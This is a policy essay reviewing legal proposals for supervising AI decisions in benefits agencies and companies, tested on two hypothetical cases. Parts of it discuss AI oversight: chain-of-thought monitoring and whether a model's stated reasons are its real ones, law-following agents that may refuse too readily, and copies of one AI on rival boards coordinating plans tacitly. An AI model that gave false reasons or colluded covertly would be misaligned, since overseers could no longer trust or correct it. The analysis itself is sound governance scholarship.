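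Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was unable to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and calls it "plainly troubling", but still finds no general justification for such a right.

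Accuracy does not justify requiring human decisions, because humans are not reliably more accurate than machines. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, after residents pressed for humans to make the decisions instead. Humans then found far fewer bad pipes.

Huq is also not persuaded that people need a human who will listen and give reasons. Officials make many serious decisions, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving reasons. A claimant may also find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings, and Huq thinks software could sometimes spare her that. He answers the complaint that machines treat people as statistics by arguing that human officials often lack evidence about the individual too.

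The last arguments Huq considers are about society as a whole. Automation makes it cheaper for a government to use its powers, and it may shift power towards organisations that hold a lot of data. Huq shares the second concern, but he doubts that individuals separately deciding whether to ask for a human could do much about it.

He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet common industry performance standards. Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions. He points out that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used this service are more likely to come back than those who never had a dispute. But the comparison is weak because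 a benefits claimant, unlike an unhappy eBay customer, cannot go elsewhere.

Huq argues convincingly that a human decision is not automatically better. But his alternative would be difficult for a claimant to use. Calibration is measured across thousands of decisions, and she knows only about her own, so she would need the agency's data and an expert to show that the system fails the standard. Even a system that meets the standard could still be wrong about her.

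He would not use machine decisions where there is too little historical data or where the decision has an ethical component, and these limits also matter for Case A. He considers welfare determinations suitable, but deciding whether someone is well enough to work partly means deciding how much pain the law expects her to endure. Experiments since 2020 have also weakened his argument that there was no strong evidence of people deferring too readily to machine learning. These experiments don't help the other side much either, because a human who defers to the software adds little to the claimant's protection.

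*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes giving people a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would add to rules that regulate the systems themselves, which had been the main focus of American proposals. It costs less than having a human decide every case, but it protects only the people who use it.

### Bills to keep AI out of company offices

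Two states have considered banning AI systems from running companies. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prohibit an AI system from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation or partnership. The bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood and marriage. Its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to say that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

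A House committee heard the bill on October 21 and November 4, 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). The committee had not approved it by April 2026, and no later hearing is on record as of June. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

Missouri's version, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", has come before the state's House of Representatives in two successive, nearly identical bills. In 2026, AI Frontiers listed four states with bans on AI personhood in force, and neither Missouri nor Ohio was among them.

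Delaware already requires human directors, so the bills would mainly affect officers and managers. They would prohibit what Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would permit. But they would add little accountability. Under existing law, Air Canada lost when it denied responsibility for its chatbot, and the US government lost when it tried to blame ChatGPT for the cancelled humanities grants.

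The bans would also be easy to avoid. A company could let an AI agent sign every contract without giving it a title, and a court would then have to decide whether signing contracts is a "similar role". Ohio's ban would probably not cover the company in Case B, even if it had a factory in Ohio, because courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about who runs a company.

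### Disclosure and closer scrutiny

Other reformers would let agencies use AI if they are open about it. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher looks for ways to make agencies reveal when they have used AI to help write a rule. One possibility is to extend the *Portland Cement* disclosure doctrine. The main objection is Crews's warning that judges might abolish the doctrine instead.

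Congress could remove that risk by writing the duty into the Administrative Procedure Act. The amended act might require agencies to state which AI system they used, for which task, and who checked the result. A vaguer duty would be nearly useless, because if half the staff use a chatbot to correct their spelling, every rule will carry a notice that AI contributed to it, and readers will learn to ignore such notices.

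Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose closer scrutiny by courts instead of a disclosure rule. Both work for Democracy Forward, the group that is suing for records about DOGE's software. They want judges to consider the following factors together:

1. How much room did Congress leave the agency to make value judgments? A court would look harder at a rule based on a phrase like "appropriate for the protection of the public health" than at one where Congress had already made the main choices, as it did when it told the Securities and Exchange Commission to require disclosures about minerals from the Congolese war zone.
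2. What did the AI do? Finding a fact or summarising a document raises few concerns, but drafting the rule or producing the analysis raises many.
3. Does the rule affect rights or safety? Their example is a policy on where to house pregnant teenagers who have arrived in the country without their parents.

The first factor partly reverses the usual approach, in which courts tend to defer more to an agency when Congress has given it broad authority. Orbea and Froude think such an agency should take more care if it uses AI. That makes sense, because a broad power leaves more choices for the software to make without anyone noticing.

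The second factor seems too lenient on summaries. If an AI agent's summary omits an important objection, the officials may never consider it, even if they write every word of the rule themselves. Orbea and Froude do expect officials to make sure that nothing relevant is missing, but that can require reading much of the material the summary was meant to spare them. They also assert that AI cannot currently weigh evidence and give reasons. That claim becomes harder to defend with each new model, and their case for scrutiny would be stronger without it.

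The test's practical weakness is that it depends on some form of disclosure, since judges cannot scrutinise a use of AI they do not know about. Agencies may face closer scrutiny even without a reform. Lauren McFerran, who heads the AFL-CIO labour federation's Tech Institute, cautioned in Government Executive that relying too much on AI to repeal rules could lead to tougher court review rather than more repeals.

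*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that courts defer more to agencies that have audited and documented their AI, and be more sceptical of those that have not. This would give agencies a reason to test their systems before anyone sues. The danger is that judges would defer to an agency because it had extensive records, even if its audit was poor and had missed many of the AI's mistakes.

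An agency can also set conditions when it buys the software, which requires no new law. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, advises agencies not to adopt tools whose workings a contract keeps secret, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's summary of her argument. But a small agency may have little bargaining power when only a few companies sell the models it wants.

### When software obeys every order

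Some proposals address the worry that AI agents will be too obedient. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, must obey the law, and can go to prison for breaking it, so they sometimes refuse improper orders. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI systems could weaken this check because a government could build them to be "unwaveringly obedient". O'Keefe would require the executive branch to get Congress's approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

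Such a change could deprive courts of evidence. In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, the acting chair's written objection became important evidence in court. If an AI agent had run the grants office, it might have sent the 1,400 letters without recording any objection.

Congress may be a weak check, however. A president whose party controls both chambers would often get approval, and officials could describe a large deployment as several small ones. A benefits office also probably would not count as one of the most abuse-prone functions, although ending 10,000 payments a month gives it considerable power over people.

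*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) instead proposes designing AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the user tells them to. The law could place duties on these agents without giving them rights. In Case A, if the Secretary's staff told a law-following agent to treat a missed appointment as proof of recovery, it would decline and explain why. Such software might have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme early.

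But the law is often unclear. Lawyers disagree about whether the Secretary may let an AI agent end payments, so a scrupulous agent would have to judge whether its own job is legal. If it refuses too readily, a software company's reading of the statute replaces the Secretary's. If it always accepts the agency's reading, it offers little protection. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to refuse clearly illegal tasks and send doubtful ones to an official, with a record that a court can see. Developers would also have to prove that the agent behaves this way under pressure, which current training methods cannot guarantee.

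### Five lessons from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, is more willing to let AI systems decide. He writes about regulating AI itself, which may become too complex for people to do alone. He notes that Congress has long had a similar problem with federal agencies, which know more than Congress does and may drift from the purposes it gave them. He draws five lessons from how the law handles this problem.

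1. *Balance freedom and control.* An agency is useless if Congress and the courts interfere with every decision, and dangerous if they never do. The Supreme Court moved the balance towards control in 2024 with *Loper Bright*. People who delegate to AI face the same choice between using its abilities and keeping it to its purpose.
2. *Delegate for a limited purpose.* Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle, and under the "major questions" doctrine it must speak very clearly before an agency may decide matters of great significance. An AI system would likewise receive a defined task, and humans might keep subjects such as military AI largely for themselves.
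3. *Use procedure where you cannot judge the substance.* A judge who knows little chemistry can still check that an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, instead of inventing some afterwards. People could demand the same of an AI system.
4. *Let the public take part.* Comments and hearings bring in facts that the experts lack, and they make the result more legitimate. An AI system that makes rules would have to consider what people tell it and respond.
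5. *Accept that others may be better at the job.* Congress could do an agency's work itself only by ceasing to be a legislature. Refusing all help from AI could be a similar mistake.

Caputo applies these lessons to AI companies, which have limited staff for red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find dangerous behaviour). An AI system could decide where to direct that effort, as long as it explained its choices and a human approved any very large change. It could also propose how capable a new model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation, though an accountable person might have to accept or reject the proposal.

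The same checks could work in Case A if Congress authorised them. The AI agent would apply a defined test, give reasons in every file and consider what the claimant sends. An official would have to approve any sharp change, such as a rise in terminations from 10,000 one month to 14,000 the next.

The comparison between agencies and AI systems has limits, which Caputo partly acknowledges by calling his analysis preliminary. Courts can discipline an agency by sending its rule back, because the officials who have to start again will remember it and have careers to protect, whereas an AI agent has no career. Checking an AI agent's reasons is also useful only if they are its real reasons. Caputo puts some hope in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the intermediate steps that a model writes down before it answers. Elliot Ping, a contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation's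 symposium, surveyed the related technique of prompting models to show such steps and found it "still in its infancy".

Caputo reasonably responds that people cannot observe an official's thinking directly either. American courts rarely let them question her about it. If researchers learn to read a model's reasoning reliably, an AI agent could become easier to check than a human official. Until then, his proposal is safest for decisions that people can check by their results.

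### Permission in stages

Utah offers an example of how to loosen supervision gradually. In a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

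| Patients | What the physician does | Who makes the prescription binding |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription beforehand | The physician |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | The AI system |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The AI system |

The legal position changes after the hundredth patient, when the AI system moves from recommending to deciding. An American benefits agency could probably run the first stage under its existing powers, but it would need a clear statutory basis for the later ones.

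Granting permission in stages lets a legislature rely on an AI agent's record instead of a forecast. But the number of checks that is enough for acne cream would be too small for Case A. If a physician checks 100 prescriptions and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 clean results, it could be about 0.6%. These are the usual 95% limits, and they assume that she notices every error. If the agent in Case A mishandled one claimant in 1,000, there would be about a 60% chance that none of those claimants appeared among the first 500 files, and the agent would then go on to harm ten people a month.

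Copying Utah's numbers makes even less sense because the agency ends nearly 500 payments every working day, so it would pass through both early stages in a little over a day. It would be better to require a person to approve every termination for three months, which would take about 5,000 hours, and then loosen supervision only if independent experts find few mistakes. A major software update should send the agent back to the first stage, because the earlier results came from a different version of the system.

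Wrongly ending a claimant's benefits can also do more harm than prescribing the wrong cream, because a patient can usually stop using the cream, while a claimant who misses two months' rent may lose her home. The agency could therefore begin with terminations that depend on a date or a death certificate, and bring in medical cases much later or not at all.

### Mandates that software can check

Blycha and colleagues propose a system of recorded mandates called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would tie each AI agent to an identified legal person. A digital document attached to the agent would set out what the agent may do and which laws apply, and software would check each act against that document when the agent attempts it. The person responsible could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Blycha and colleagues also argue that organisations should deal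 only with registered agents.

The proposal addresses the "legal attribution gap", the difficulty of establishing who is legally responsible for an AI agent's acts. In Case B, the registry would help both sides. The supplier's computer would find the $5 million limit in the registry and reject the $7 million order before anyone cut any steel.

A recorded mandate is much less helpful when applying the limit requires judgment. Software can compare a price with a number, but a rule that every purchase must "serve the company's interests" would need another AI system to interpret it. The responsible legal person could also be a company with no money, a gap that remained in Argentina's revised plan. The registry would be of little use until most businesses joined. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical testing as an open question.

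In Case A, a registry could prove that the Secretary had authorised the AI agent, but it could not give her the power to do so if the statute withheld that power.

### AI directors with votes

In *Codifying Command*, Kelley (2026) argues that corporate law should let AI systems serve on boards alongside human directors, with full authority to decide. She thinks the AI systems' analysis would improve boards' performance and oversight, and that the rule requiring directors to be natural persons is increasingly outdated. She suggests using a power of attorney, a company that serves as a "wrapper" around the AI system, or bylaws that delegate decisions to it until legislatures change the rule.

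None of these interim routes looks secure in Delaware. The ban on directors voting by proxy is a problem for the power of attorney, a wrapper company cannot be a director because it is not a natural person, and moving the board's powers elsewhere requires a charter provision rather than a bylaw.

Changing the statute would solve those problems but raise a harder one, which is who pays when an AI director's vote leads to a loss. On a board of four humans and an AI system, the AI system would cast the deciding vote on a takeover that split the humans two against two. If the deal went badly because nobody had looked into the target, stockholders could try to sue the humans who voted for it. They could not recover anything from the AI system unless the law made its developer or the company's insurer pay.

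Another risk is that the same model would sit on many boards. US antitrust law generally forbids one person to serve as a director of two large competitors. If six rival airlines each appointed a copy of one AI system, a court would have to decide whether that rule applied. The six boards might also make similar plans without talking to each other. Kelley's aim of better analysis doesn't require giving the AI a vote. A board can already have an AI system attend, criticise every proposal and put its objections in the minutes, while the humans decide and remain liable.

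### The proposals applied to the two cases

Most of the proposals would affect only one of the two test cases.

| Proposal | Case A: ending benefit payments | Case B: acquisitions and supply contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Delegable Core | A person decides every termination | Little effect, because it concerns government power |
| Right to a human decision | A person decides if the claimant insists | No effect on dealings between companies |
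| Right to a well-calibrated machine decision | The AI agent may decide if it meets the standard | No effect |
| Ohio and Missouri bills | No effect | The AI agent could not be an officer or manager, but a Delaware company is probably outside the ban |
| Disclosure and closer scrutiny | A court looks harder at new rules that AI helped to write | No effect |
| Approval by Congress | Needed only if benefits count as an abuse-prone function | No effect |
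| Law-following AI agents | The agent refuses to apply a test that conflicts with the statute | The agent refuses to skip a sanctions check |
| Caputo's five lessons | The agent decides within a defined task and gives reasons | The board could adopt similar checks without new law |
| Permission in stages | A person approves everything at first, then checks samples | The agent could start with small supply orders |
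| Recorded mandates | Prove who authorised the agent, but cannot create a missing power | Block the $7 million order |
| AI directors | No effect | The AI system votes on acquisitions |

Some of the proposals would work better together. Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 terminations in Case A depend on a date or an official record, and the other 4,000 on whether someone is well enough to work. Congress could reserve the medical decisions for officials and let the AI agent make the others after a trial in stages. Officials could then spend their 1,670 hours a month on the medical files, giving each one 25 minutes instead of the ten they would have if they had to sign every decision, so the claimants with the most to explain would get more of their attention.

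Case B needs less legislation because the board itself can already limit and supervise the AI agent. Delaware would have to amend its statute only if it wanted to give the agent a vote on the board.
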